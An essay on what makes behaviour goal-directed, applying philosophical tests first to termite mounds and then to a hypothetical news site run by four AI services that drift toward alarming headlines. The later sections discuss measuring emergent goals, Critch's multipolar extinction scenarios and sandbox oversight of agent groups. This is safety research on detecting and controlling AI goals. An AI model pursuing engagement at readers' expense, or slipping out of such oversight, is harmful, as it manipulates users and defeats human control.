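A physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed the feedback test in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They wanted a definition of purpose that would cover both animals and machines, but they didn't think every machine had a purpose of its own. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a final state that its movement is directed toward, but a clock does not, even though people design clocks for a purpose.

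By their definition, a system pursues a goal if the difference between its present state and the final one, called the error, controls what it does. If the torpedo points too far left, it turns right. This is negative feedback, since the response makes the error smaller. They contrasted it with a snake's strike, which is so fast that the snake probably gets no information about the frog once the strike has begun. They also distinguished simple feedback from prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be.

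A colony passes this test only if it acts differently when it is far from its goal, and the difference brings it closer. Building doesn't seem to pass the test for shape, because nobody has found a signal that workers could use to detect how far the mound is from its final form. In Ocko and colleagues' model, workers stop adding soil when the odour at the surface falls to a threshold. They are correcting the odour, and the mound ends up with whatever shape brings it to that threshold.

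Humidity is a better candidate for a goal. Turner found that workers carry water into the mound when it is dry and out when it is wet, so they correct errors in both directions. They may do this only because they themselves are thirsty or too wet. Rosenblueth and colleagues would not have seen that as an objection, because they deliberately left a system's inner workings out of their definition of purpose.

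For gas exchange to count as a goal, stale air would have to make workers open passages. Some species reportedly open and close small holes in this way. Nobody has shown such a response in the two species whose mounds have had their airflow measured directly, and the Indian termites' habit of sealing drilled holes counts against it.

### The marble in the bowl

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel wrote about goals in a chapter of *The Structure of Science* (1961) and, according to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, returned to them in those lectures. He looked for two signs that behaviour is directed at a goal. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to prevent that end.

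Nagel's example was human blood, which stays about 90% water. When we drink, the kidneys remove more water, and when we sweat, they remove less and the muscles release some. The body can reach 90% from above or below, and in more than one way.

A marble in a bowl also passes this test. It rolls to the bottom from any side and returns if pushed. Nagel didn't think the marble had a goal, so he added the condition that the variables governing the system must be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers several versions of this condition and finds a counterexample to each. If we require two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies as goal-directed, because its length changes with the temperature while gravity stays the same. If we require two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath qualifies.

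Nagel's last version used the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that control the steam supply. When the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the arms, so the balance between them depends on how people connected the parts as well as on the laws of nature. Bedau replies that we can also disconnect the marble from its bowl by smashing the bowl. He thinks such definitions fail because they leave out value. This seems right about the marble, which is no better off at the bottom, whereas a damp nest is good for termites. But value can't be the whole answer, since a cave roof is good for the bats under it but has no goal.

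Several things that look like regulation in a mound are like the marble. The mass of soil keeps the nest's temperature steady even in abandoned mounds. Some researchers doubt that the mound regulates temperature at all, and Karibi-Botoye and colleagues call the question unsettled. They also describe a *Trinervitermes trinervoides* mound that researchers damaged while installing instruments. The nest cooled until the termites repaired the mound. Soil can't repair itself, so the repair is better evidence of persistence than months of steady temperatures, although the termites may have been responding to the hole rather than the cold.

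The same reasoning counts against treating the daily reversal of airflow as evidence of a goal, because King and colleagues found the reversal in a mound with no termites. If the colony has a goal concerning gas exchange, the evidence for it must come from how termites build and alter the mound. The carbon dioxide level in the Indian nest isn't persistent in Nagel's sense, because it rises and falls every day. The colony may still act to keep the level below some upper limit, but nobody has tested this by raising it past such a limit.

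A fair test of whether the mound's shape is a goal has to change the conditions. The colony whose mound Turner scraped away rebuilt it in the same form, which seems to make shape a better candidate for a goal, but a marble also returns to the same place in a bowl as long as nobody moves the bowl.

### Forest mounds and savannah mounds

In *The effects of temperature on the architecture and distribution of Macrotermes bellicosus* (1998), Korb and Linsenmair compared each mound's surface area with that of a smooth cone of the same height and width. They worked in Comoé National Park in Ivory Coast, where the species lives both in open savannah and in the cooler forest along the rivers. A smooth cone three metres high and two metres wide has about ten square metres of surface above the ground. If ridges and turrets bring this to 20, the ratio is two. Savannah mounds had higher ratios than the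 domes in the forest.

Korb and Linsenmair then reduced the shade around some forest mounds. The surface ratio rose, and Korb (2003) adds in *Thermoregulation and ventilation of termite mounds* that the mounds came to resemble savannah mounds and that their carbon dioxide levels fell. In the opposite experiment, Korb and Linsenmair shaded mounds with grass roofs. The air around the mounds cooled, and then the nests cooled too, which confirms that the outside temperature affects the nest.

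Korb explains the two shapes as a compromise between warmth and fresh air. If A is the surface area of the mound, a rough version of the argument takes two equations:

T_nest − T_out = H / (hA)

c_nest − c_out = P / (gA)

H is the heat and P the carbon dioxide that the colony and its fungus produce, and *h* and *g* measure how easily heat and gas pass through each square metre of wall. A colony that halves A doubles the warmth it gains over the outside air, but also doubles its excess carbon dioxide. The fungus then becomes less active, so H falls and the colony loses some of the added warmth. Thicker walls have much the same effect, because they reduce both *h* and *g*.

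Korb and Linsenmair (1998), in *Experimental heating of Macrotermes bellicosus (Isoptera, Macrotermitinae) mounds*, supported the first half of this explanation by heating mounds in both habitats. Forest mounds could store more heat, as we would expect if their shape helps keep the nest warm. Even so, forest nests average about 28°C, two degrees below the best temperature for the fungus, and forest colonies produce fewer offspring over their lifetime than savannah colonies.

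Small colonies build thick-walled domes in both habitats. They produce little heat and need little air, so a dome has almost no disadvantage for them. In the savannah, the walls get thinner and ridges appear as the colony grows.

Korb considers a rival explanation, that the mound's shape serves ventilation rather than warmth. Air circulates through the ridges of a savannah mound only if the surroundings get hot enough by day. The forest rarely gets that hot, so ridges would be useless there, and turrets that let warm air out at the top would work better. The low nest temperatures would then be a side effect of poor ventilation.

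She gives three reasons for thinking the rival explanation isn't enough. Colonies elsewhere in Ivory Coast build several large turrets, and forest colonies could improve their air by doing the same, but they don't. Forest mounds of all sizes have simple surfaces, including those too small to need ridges. Thick layers of earth also separate the forest nest from its turrets, which makes sense as insulation but not as ventilation. These are good arguments against the rival explanation, though they rely on assumptions about what termites would have done if they had been solving a different problem.

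*M. bellicosus* evidently does not keep to one mound shape, since the termites changed the shape when the forest got warmer. We would expect this if the shape were a means to some other end, such as a warm nest with tolerable air, and mounds of different shapes could achieve it. In Nagel's terms, that would be plasticity.

We would also expect ridges to grow after shade is removed if the termites had no goal of regulating the nest's temperature. Without shade, the mound gets more sun and wind, so its surface dries faster. If Facchini and colleagues are right that workers drop pellets where water evaporates fastest, a bump on a sunny mound could attract more soil than one in the shade, and ridges could grow without any response to the nest's temperature. Korb and Linsenmair changed the surroundings of the whole mound, so we can't tell from their result which explanation is right.

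### A mound that a computer would choose

*M. michaelseni* in Namibia builds a spire that leans north by about 19°, towards the midday sun. Mounds under trees are more upright. *How the thermal environment shapes the structure of termite mounds* describes a computer search for the mound shape that would keep the nest coolest, given the sun, the wind and the colony's own heat. The program started with 60 random shapes, kept the better ones, combined and altered them, and stopped after 20 generations without improvement.

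For an average site and a mature colony, the program's best shape was as tall as its base was wide, compared with a measured ratio of 0.9, and its spire was 45% as wide as the base, compared with a measured 42%. The lean was less accurate, at 12°. It reached the measured 19° only when the researchers raised the ratio of sunshine to colony heat about tenfold, equivalent to a colony producing around five watts instead of 50. Without internal channels, the best shape was 1.5 times as tall as it was wide and leaned 27°.

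When the researchers searched for the shape that best cleared gas from the nest, the proportions were similar but the spire stood upright. So the lean, at least in this model, has to do with heat. The match in proportions is impressive for such a simple model, but a search like this always finds a best shape for whatever the researchers choose to minimise, which here was the nest's temperature. They acknowledge that the program would need a different target for Korb's forest termites, which have trouble keeping warm. The model shows that the Namibian shape sheds heat well, but not that termites are trying to shed heat, because a mound could have the same proportions if workers were following odour or damp air.

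### What the building was selected for

A different test depends on a trait's history under natural selection. In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, Millikan developed the idea into the view she held against Dennett, that a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it spread.

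A mound's shape counts as a goal if colonies whose workers built that kind of mound founded more new colonies because of it. This is likely, but no one has measured it. Colonies in forest and savannah produce different numbers of offspring, but this doesn't show that mound shape is the cause, because the two habitats differ in many other ways. Workers' responses to moisture probably also spread because they kept nests damp, and the porous wall probably lasted because it let gas out.

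Antlers have a function and so pass this test, but they do not have a goal. Wright used freshwater plankton to show that a behavior's goal can differ from its function. They move up and down during the day, and experiments with artificial light show that this keeps the light around them constant. Wright thought constant light was their goal, and that the function of the movement was to give them a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha says the benefit is more likely protection from predators, but he accepts the distinction.

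Termites could be in the same position. Suppose workers respond only to damp air, and the tunnels they leave open in the rainy season also let carbon dioxide out. Damp air would then be the nearest thing to a goal, and gas exchange might be part of the function even though no worker responded to carbon dioxide. Okasha adds that we choose partly by convention which effect in a chain to call "the" function. Damp air helps the fungus grow, the fungus feeds the termites, and well-fed colonies found new ones. Selection favoured all of these effects.

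### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea has argued since 2012 that goal-directed things are directed by something larger that surrounds them. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea 2023) gives the example of sea turtles, which find the beach where they hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field. A turtle that drifts off course can find its way again because it is still inside the field. The field supplies the direction, and the turtle's brain and muscles carry out the journey. Dung beetles steer by the Milky Way, and they lost their way when experimenters blocked their view of the sky with small head shields.

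McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, says that goal-directed behaviour arises when an entity has some freedom and some direction from above. A termite carrying a pellet at the edge of a mound fits this description well. It wanders, but the humidity around it keeps bringing it to the place where damp air meets dry. Its goal, however, would be the edge of the damp air, and the mound would be a by-product of many workers reaching that edge.

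On this test, the mound's shape would count as a goal only if some surrounding field directed the building as a whole. The sun, the soil and the colony's odour all influence the shape, but each new wall also changes the odour and humidity, so the mound helps to make the field that guides its builders. A migrating turtle, by contrast, does not change the magnetic field that guides it. Gas exchange is even harder to count as a goal, because workers inside a Namibian mound have almost no carbon dioxide gradient to follow.

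Babcock and McShea accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally, and they say much the same about rain that runs down the banks into a lake. Nagel would have seen this as a failure of their account. The account usefully allows degrees, but because even rainwater counts as goal-directed under it, we can't use it to decide whether the colony has purposes in anything like Turner's sense.

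One of their examples suggests a sharper test of whether a colony stores a shape. The biologist Michael Levin altered the electrical state of flatworms after cutting off their heads and tails, and some grew a head at each end. When he cut these worms again, they regrew two heads, although their genes hadn't changed. The altered form had evidently left a lasting record in the worm's body. Experimenters could reshape a mound, wait for the termites to finish working on it, and then remove the mound. If the colony rebuilt the altered form instead of the usual one, it would be much harder to deny that the colony had a stored shape.

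### How the candidates do

The table applies each test to each candidate. The entries for function are the least certain.

| Candidate | Feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Selected function | Guidance by a field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the mound | No; no known signal of error in shape | Partly; it regrows, but changes with the climate | Likely, as a means to other things | Partly; the mound alters its own field |
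| Humidity of the nest | Probably; workers correct in both directions | Probably; no one has tested it with a lasting disturbance | Likely | Yes, for single workers |
| Gas exchange | Unproven, except perhaps in some species with holes | Doubtful; carbon dioxide swings daily in the Indian mound | Likely | Doubtful; little gradient inside Namibian mounds |

Humidity is the best candidate for a goal of the colony. Shape is the worst, although it is what makes people think of an architect. Dennett could accept the whole table. Turner probably could too, but he would say that a colony that regulates its humidity wants to do so, and the four tests are not designed to detect wanting. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought science could use the idea of purpose without the idea of wanting.

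### Robots with a client

Builders can lack a picture of the finished structure even when someone else has one. Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal demonstrated this in 2014 with TERMES, a team of three small climbing robots inspired by termites. A user specifies a structure made of blocks, and a program called a compiler turns it into local rules that tell a robot which way to travel over the structure and when it may add a block. The robots sense only what is close to them. They have no central controller, and none of them tracks the overall progress.

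A simplified version with an invented structure shows how this can work. The user wants a row of five stacks with heights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Each robot walks along the row from the left, carrying one block. It adds the block to the first stack that is below its target height and would end up no more than one block higher than its neighbours, because robots can climb only one block at a time.

The first three robots put their blocks on stacks 1, 2 and 3. The fourth adds a block to stack 2, the fifth starts stack 4, and after nine trips the row is finished. If someone removes the top block, the next robot replaces it. No robot has compared the row with a picture of the finished one, though anyone who read the rules could work out what it would look like.

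So the row was the user's goal, even though the robots didn't know it. Similarly, the termites' ignorance doesn't by itself show that nobody intended the mound. Engineers also choose such methods for their own purposes. *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (Rossi, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2021), a guide that helps designers pick an algorithm for their task, includes termite-inspired construction.

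To conclude that the mound was nobody's goal, we also need to know where the termites' rules came from. The robots' rules came from a compiler and a user who had a goal, whereas the termites' rules came from natural selection. In 2003 Korb wrote that nobody could yet explain the large features of a mound through simple interactions between workers. Ocko and colleagues have since made some progress on this with their model, but Dennett's argument still depends more on what we know about selection than about building.

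### Making the cue and the nest disagree

The mound's by-products and its regulated conditions are normally hard to tell apart, because the cue at a building site tends to change along with the state of the nest. For example, dry air at an opening often means that the nest is losing water. An experiment could separate the two only by changing the cue without changing the state of the nest, or the reverse. Korb similarly says that researchers should test each model by changing one key quantity in the field.

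A simple balance shows what to look for. Let *w* be the rate at which the colony adds water to the nest's air and *g* the ease with which vapour escapes. At a constant temperature, and ignoring water from the soil,

humidity inside = humidity outside + *w*/*g*.

Suppose the humidity is 95% inside the nest and 40% outside, so *w*/*g* is 55 points. If the outside humidity falls to 20% and the termites do nothing, the nest falls to 75%. To get back to 95%, they must raise *w*/*g* to 75, either by adding 36% more water or by making the mound 27% less leaky. A return to 95% while the outside air stayed dry would indicate regulation.

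In the field, researchers could pump dry air at the nest's usual temperature and carbon dioxide level into several *M. michaelseni* nests during the rainy season. They would keep the air damp at the openings where workers build, perhaps with an improved version of Bardunias and colleagues' plastic cups. Other colonies would get ordinary nest air through the same equipment, and researchers would use an abandoned mound to measure how far humidity falls when no termites respond.

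If workers follow only the air at the building site, they should keep extending the tunnels outwards even as the nest dries. If the colony regulates its humidity, workers should close the openings or bring in more water, and the nest should recover while the pump is still running. The reverse experiment would keep the nest damp and blow dry air across the openings. Workers that follow the local cue should then close the openings even though the nest doesn't need it.

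Recovery wouldn't prove that any termite represents the nest's humidity. Workers from a dry nest might simply be thirsty, fetch more water and spill some. That would still be regulation, because the state of the nest would control the work. The researchers could then cut off the colony's usual source of water and see whether it found another way to recover, such as thickening the wall. We wouldn't expect a single reflex to produce this second way of recovering, which is what Nagel meant by plasticity.

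Researchers could use the same set-up to test for a goal concerning air, with extra carbon dioxide in place of dryness, and to put the two goals in conflict. Korb expects that termites in very dry places would have to accept worse air to save water, and notes that this could be tested. In the example above, making the mound 27% less leaky would raise the nest's excess carbon dioxide by about a third, from 5% to nearly 7%, if gas and vapour escape by the same route. Researchers could raise the carbon dioxide in steps and record the level at which the termites stopped sealing the wall.

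## Four views on goals in an AI system made of many parts

Pumping dry air into a termite nest for weeks while keeping its building sites damp would be slow and expensive. The same kind of experiment is faster and cheaper on an AI system, because engineers can read what its parts write to one another, run it again, and change the effects of its actions. Researchers have proposed formulas for measuring the degree to which a system pursues a goal, but people who accept the same measurements can still hold any of four views about what a goal is in a system with many parts.

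### A news site that holds its readers

Suppose a news site uses four narrow AI services. A labeller marks each new article as alarming or calm. A headline writer gives it a headline in the style of those that have drawn the most clicks. A picker chooses an alarming or a calm article for the top of the page each hour, depending on which label has had more clicks lately. An alert sender notifies readers' phones of the top article. The services never exchange messages, but they share a file that lists each article's label, headline and clicks.

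One week, alarming articles happen to get a few more clicks than usual. The picker puts more of them at the top, where the alerts bring them even more clicks. The headline writer copies their style, and the labeller, which also reads headlines, starts marking borderline articles as alarming. A few months later, the average reader spends 14 minutes a day on the site instead of 10. Nobody told any of the services to increase reading time, and the file doesn't contain that number.

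The file works like the soil in a mound, since each service responds to what the others have left in it. If the site's owner looked only at the daily figures, they might well conclude that the site is trying to keep its readers.

### The goal that predicts best

On Dennett's intentional stance, the owner is right if the best way to predict what the site will do is to treat it as trying to hold its readers. A rival editor who had never seen the instructions could guess tomorrow's top story by asking which one would keep people reading. Someone who read the four sets of instructions one at a time could easily miss that the whole page was about to turn alarming.

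People already treat companies as having goals. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) compares companies with AI systems because both can be non-human agents with goals. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) counts only certain organised collectives as agents, so a crowd at a bus stop wouldn't qualify.

An organised group can need a description of its own, because its decisions can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose a company's three directors agree to build a factory only if demand is rising and loans are cheap. One director thinks both are true, another thinks only that demand is rising, and the third thinks only that loans are cheap. A majority accepts each condition, so a board that votes on the conditions separately will build the factory, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. To predict what this company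 will do, we have to look at which conditions the board accepts, not at what most directors want.

The file does something similar for the news site, because all four services act on the click counts in it. But a board can notice that two of its decisions conflict and reconsider. Nothing in the four services does that, so List might not count them as a group agent. Whether they count matters in practice, because he thinks holding a group responsible can cover harms for which no individual bears enough of the blame.

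MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They work out how a system with a given goal and a given level of success would behave if we assumed nothing else about it, which means taking the most random behaviour that reaches that level of success. For a single choice, this behaviour is

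π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

Here *s* is what the system can observe, *d* is an option, and U measures how well the goal is met. The sum runs over all the options d′. The number β says how strongly the goal governs the choice. At zero the system picks at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option. MEG then compares this prediction with random guessing:

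MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

D is what the system chose, *n* is the number of options, and the sum covers all its choices. E is the average over the system's real behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse that has two directions to choose from and goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

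Suppose that in nine hours out of ten, the picker on the news site chooses the article that will get more clicks. The best prediction based on the goal of clicks has an average log probability of −0.33, and a random guess has −0.69, so the score is 0.37. Over a day, the hourly scores add up to 8.8. This means a day's choices would typically be thousands of times more likely from a system that pursues clicks this reliably than from one that tosses a coin.

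The score ignores whether the system does well or badly at the goal, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. It is zero for any result that the system can't affect. It also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small simulated world where an agent must reach a goal beside a cliff, and the score fell when they enlarged the goal area. If many kinds of behaviour would reach a goal, reaching it is weak evidence of pursuing it. For example, in a season with a war and an election, almost any front page might have held readers for 14 minutes.

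The bigger difficulty is that two goals can get the same score. Suppose that in four hours out of five, the article that gets more clicks also keeps readers on the site longer, and the services have no data showing which hours are the exceptions. A system with the goal of long visits could do no better than choose the article that gets more clicks. That goal therefore predicts the same choices as the goal of clicks, and it also scores 0.37. If the file showed the exceptions and the services made the same choices anyway, they would choose the article that holds readers longer in only 74% of hours, and the score for long visits would drop to 0.12. So the same choices can be strong or weak evidence for a goal, depending on the information available to the system.

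Poor results can also come from a lack of ability. A news site might aim for long visits as much as any other but get few because its headline writer is clumsy. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how readily a model uses abilities it has already shown. They found that most models were not fully goal-directed by this measure.

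### Somewhere to keep the goal

The tie is a good argument for the view that a system must represent a goal somewhere and use that representation to choose its actions. Someone who says the site wants clicks and someone who says it wants long visits will predict the same top stories as long as the same stories produce both. When they don't, who is right depends on what is inside the system. The picker reads a column of clicks, and nothing in the services or the file stands for the length of a visit. On this view, the site aims at clicks, and the longer visits are a by-product.

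If this view is right and a goal is a particular entry that governs the choices, an engineer should also be able to change the behaviour by changing that entry. MacDermott and colleagues think that looking inside a system could have advantages over watching what it does, because it might still work when conditions change. They measured behaviour instead because reading the goals of a neural network is much harder.

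A system made of many parts is in one way easier to interpret than a single network, because its parts communicate largely in ordinary text. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), agents in current systems may talk to one another but often lack shared models of goals, resources or dependencies. If so, most such systems have no goals as wholes on this view. Readers of the news site would still spend an extra four minutes a day on alarming stories.

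Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a system contains goals that can be found. They imagine a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They say it is still looking for cheese, because a goal depends partly on the surroundings, not only on what is in the mouse's head. By the same reasoning, a system that represents only clicks could still be pursuing long visits. The paper also cites research in which mice's brain activity tracked progress through a task instead of encoding a particular goal.

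To test whether goals can be read directly, researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows that raw weights can be a bad place to look for goals, since very different weights can do the same job. The result is weaker evidence against reading goals from a network's activity while it is working, and weaker still for a system that writes its click counts in a file.

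Their other objection applies to any method of measuring goal-directedness. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and its behaviour may fit all three. Likewise, the picker could be after clicks this hour or clicks this week. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective and that a score measures only how well a model of the system fits. This might not have bothered Dennett, who thought several interpretations could fit the same behaviour, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hoped the score would settle an argument.

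More recent work combines the two approaches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers first check what an agent can do, then alter its environment and give it several goals at once, and also probe its internal representations. Combining approaches makes sense for the news site too, since the file suggests that clicks are the goal and an experiment can check whether the services use them.

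### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This suggests an experiment that doesn't require looking inside the system: change the effects of its actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

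Their example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It has a 75% chance of sliding the way it chooses, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, choosing right works only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns this and starts choosing left passes the test.

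They also ask what the mouse cares about for its own sake. Suppose its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

Two changes would test the news site. In one, readers get tired of alarming articles and click more on calm ones. In the other, a redesign puts a short summary at the top of every article, so people who click more now finish sooner and spend less time on the site. The researchers would have to leave each change in place long enough for the system to learn from it. The table gives the result we would expect from the instructions.

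| What we count as the system | Does it adapt when alarming articles lose clicks? | Does it adapt when clicks shorten visits? |
|---|---|---|
| One service without the file | No | No |
| Four services and the file | Yes | No |
| The same, plus an owner who keeps whichever version holds readers longest | Yes | Yes |

A single service follows fixed instructions, but the services and the file together adapt to the first change, because new clicks enter the file and the picker follows them. After the redesign, the services would keep pursuing clicks while visits got shorter. So the test identifies clicks as the goal of the services and the file, as reading the instructions would also show. The test also breaks the tie in the MEG scores, which describe the system's behavior only under the conditions in which someone measured it.

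The result depends on which variables the analyst includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the analyst recorded only the picker's choices and the length of visits, the site would seem to adapt to changes in what keeps people reading, because some of those changes come through clicks. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test requires the analyst to mark some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules that connect causes with effects. The same situation can be described with or without them, and the test finds an agent in only one description. The test also gives a yes or no, while MEG gives a degree.

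The test can find one agent or several in the same system, depending on how detailed the model is. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common machine learning design, the actor-critic, in which a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" chooses actions based on those predictions. In a detailed model, the critic and the actor are separate agents. The critic aims only to predict accurately and the actor only to do what the critic rates highest, so neither has reward as its own goal. In a coarser but also accurate model, the whole system is a single agent trying to get reward. This is probably the clearest case of a whole with a goal that neither of its parts has.

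Kenton and colleagues' method can also merge agents that we would normally keep apart. When a person and a robot assistant share a goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to correct. Someone who thinks a system's goal is whichever one best predicts its behavior could reply that a team with one goal is one agent, at least for some purposes.

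The calculations quickly get too large when there are many agents. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to reason about what the other will do. If each of the four services had ten options an hour, there would be 10,000 combinations in the first hour and 100 million over two hours. An analyst can avoid this by treating the services as one agent, but whether they are one agent is the question being asked.

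*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when several individuals make up one collective agent. It holds that any account of goal-directedness has to consider what the supposed agent would have done in other circumstances. For the news site, we might ask whether the other services would find a new way to keep readers if the headline writer stopped working. Nothing in their instructions would make them do so.

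### The goal of whoever did the choosing

On the third view, shown in the bottom row of the table, the goal belongs to whoever or whatever selected the arrangement. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point with a thermostat. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test. The same goes for most AI systems that learn by trial and error. Training would have produced a different system if actions had different effects, but the system no longer adapts once training ends.

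Suppose the owner of the news site tries four versions of the instructions each month, and their average visit lengths vary around the current one with a standard deviation of one minute. The best of the four will on average be about one standard deviation better, so keeping it adds about a minute a month, and visits go from 10 minutes to 14 in four months. None of the services needs any information about visit length. The site has these instructions rather than others because they held readers longest. To stop visits from getting longer, someone has to persuade the owner to choose differently, because replacing one set of instructions would only lead to another selected in the same way.

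In favour of this view, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) says that software agents do not yet set their own goals unless their developers have given them an overall goal. But the developers of the four services may have wanted only an up-to-date front page. So even if every system was built to serve a developer's goal, that doesn't show that anyone had every result as a goal.

The view is least convincing when nobody does the choosing. Suppose advertisers pay 50 news sites by the minute, and any site with visits shorter than 12 minutes goes out of business. The survivors will have long visits, even if no owner looked at visit length. If advertisers switched to paying by the click, different sites would survive, so the market as a whole seems to pass the adaptation test. By the same reasoning, natural selection together with termites would pass it.

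A defender of the third view can accept that markets have goals, or say that long visits are only what the market selected for. The second answer is better because it keeps the distinction biologists make about antlers, between a function and a goal, and doesn't suggest that somebody in the market wanted the result. But with that answer, there is no goal on the third view in the cases most like the termites'.

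### Where the process leads

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks that looking for an agent with a goal can distract people from the danger. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. His "robust agent-agnostic processes" are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process" (quoted in *AI alignment reading group*). His obvious examples are wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that people may be able to predict what happens in a market better from its roles, such as producer and consumer, than from facts about particular firms.

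We could test whether the news site is such a process by replacing its services one at a time with rival products. Suppose visits still lengthen to between 13 and 15 minutes whichever service we replace, but stay at 10 minutes when we delete the click column from the file. Then the longer visits depend on how the services are connected, and examining any one service for bad intentions would be a waste of time. The owner can act on this result without deciding whether the site has a goal.

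In one of Critch's stories, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Competition pushes each company to produce more, even if its customers or shareholders would prefer otherwise. A critic replied that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate everything and trade in the same web just as efficiently, and asked when it would have to act against their interests. If the critic is right, making each AI system faithful to its owners would largely solve the problem. Critch's position is stronger when the harm falls on people who own none of the companies, such as the news site's readers.

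Still, the question of goals matters because it affects which remedies will last. Suppose a regulator limits the site to one alert a day, and visits fall from 14 minutes to 11. If the four services are only following clicks, visits will probably stay at around 11 minutes. If the owner is still selecting for long visits, they may return to 14 minutes in a few months through more frightening headlines or some new trick. A process that finds another route when someone blocks the first needs a different response from one that doesn't. Ernest Nagel meant his plasticity test to pick out the same difference.

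### Advanced AI from many services

These views bear directly on a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued against the usual picture of very advanced AI as a single rational agent that maximises some quantity. He thought advanced abilities could come from many AI services, with agents as only one kind of product among them. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

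All four services on the news site fit that description. The headline writer produces one headline in a second or two and stops. But the file persists between tasks, and the feedback that made the page alarming passes through it. So limiting each service doesn't limit the whole system, and Drexler's proposal needs some control over what services share and how long it lasts. If a goal has to be represented somewhere, that control mostly means checking that nobody has written an open-ended aim into the shared records. If a system's goal is whatever goal best predicts its behavior, a collection of harmless services might already be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid, and someone would have to test the collection as a whole.

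In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reader who had discussed the proposal with Drexler finds the ideas important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions. Another objection is that some people will want an open-ended agent anyway, for instance to make as much money as possible for them with hardly any supervision. A set of bounded services doesn't offer that. Drexler later thought his general model fitted the development of language models quite well, even though the technology was very different from what he had expected.

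Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the ways that groups of AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The news site doesn't fit easily into any of these. Its services work together smoothly and have no competing interests. Collusion comes closest, since their cooperation is the problem, but they haven't agreed on anything. The paper's list of seven risk factors is more useful here because it separates selection pressures from emergent agency. Someone worried about emergent agency would test whether the whole site adapts to keep its readers, while someone worried about selection pressures would look at what the owner rewards, even if the site didn't adapt.

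The most direct response to the problem comes from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a group of less capable agents with complementary skills rather than as one system. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and say that safety research has given it too little attention. They propose putting agents in "sandbox economies", where they trade with one another under rules that provide for record-keeping, reputation tracking and oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes sandboxes that can be more or less closed off from the ordinary economy, and suggests that high-risk sectors might require agents to be tested in a sealed one first.

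To test the services in a sealed sandbox, the news site's owner would run them on simulated readers and log every entry in the file. The owner could then repeat the redesign and the limit on alerts without frightening real readers. Rajcic and Søgaard also recommend simulation, because it lets researchers watch how behaviour develops without first deciding what the goal is. They admit that people may later use the agents in ways the simulation didn't include. The test would also be useless if the simulated readers never got tired of alarming headlines.

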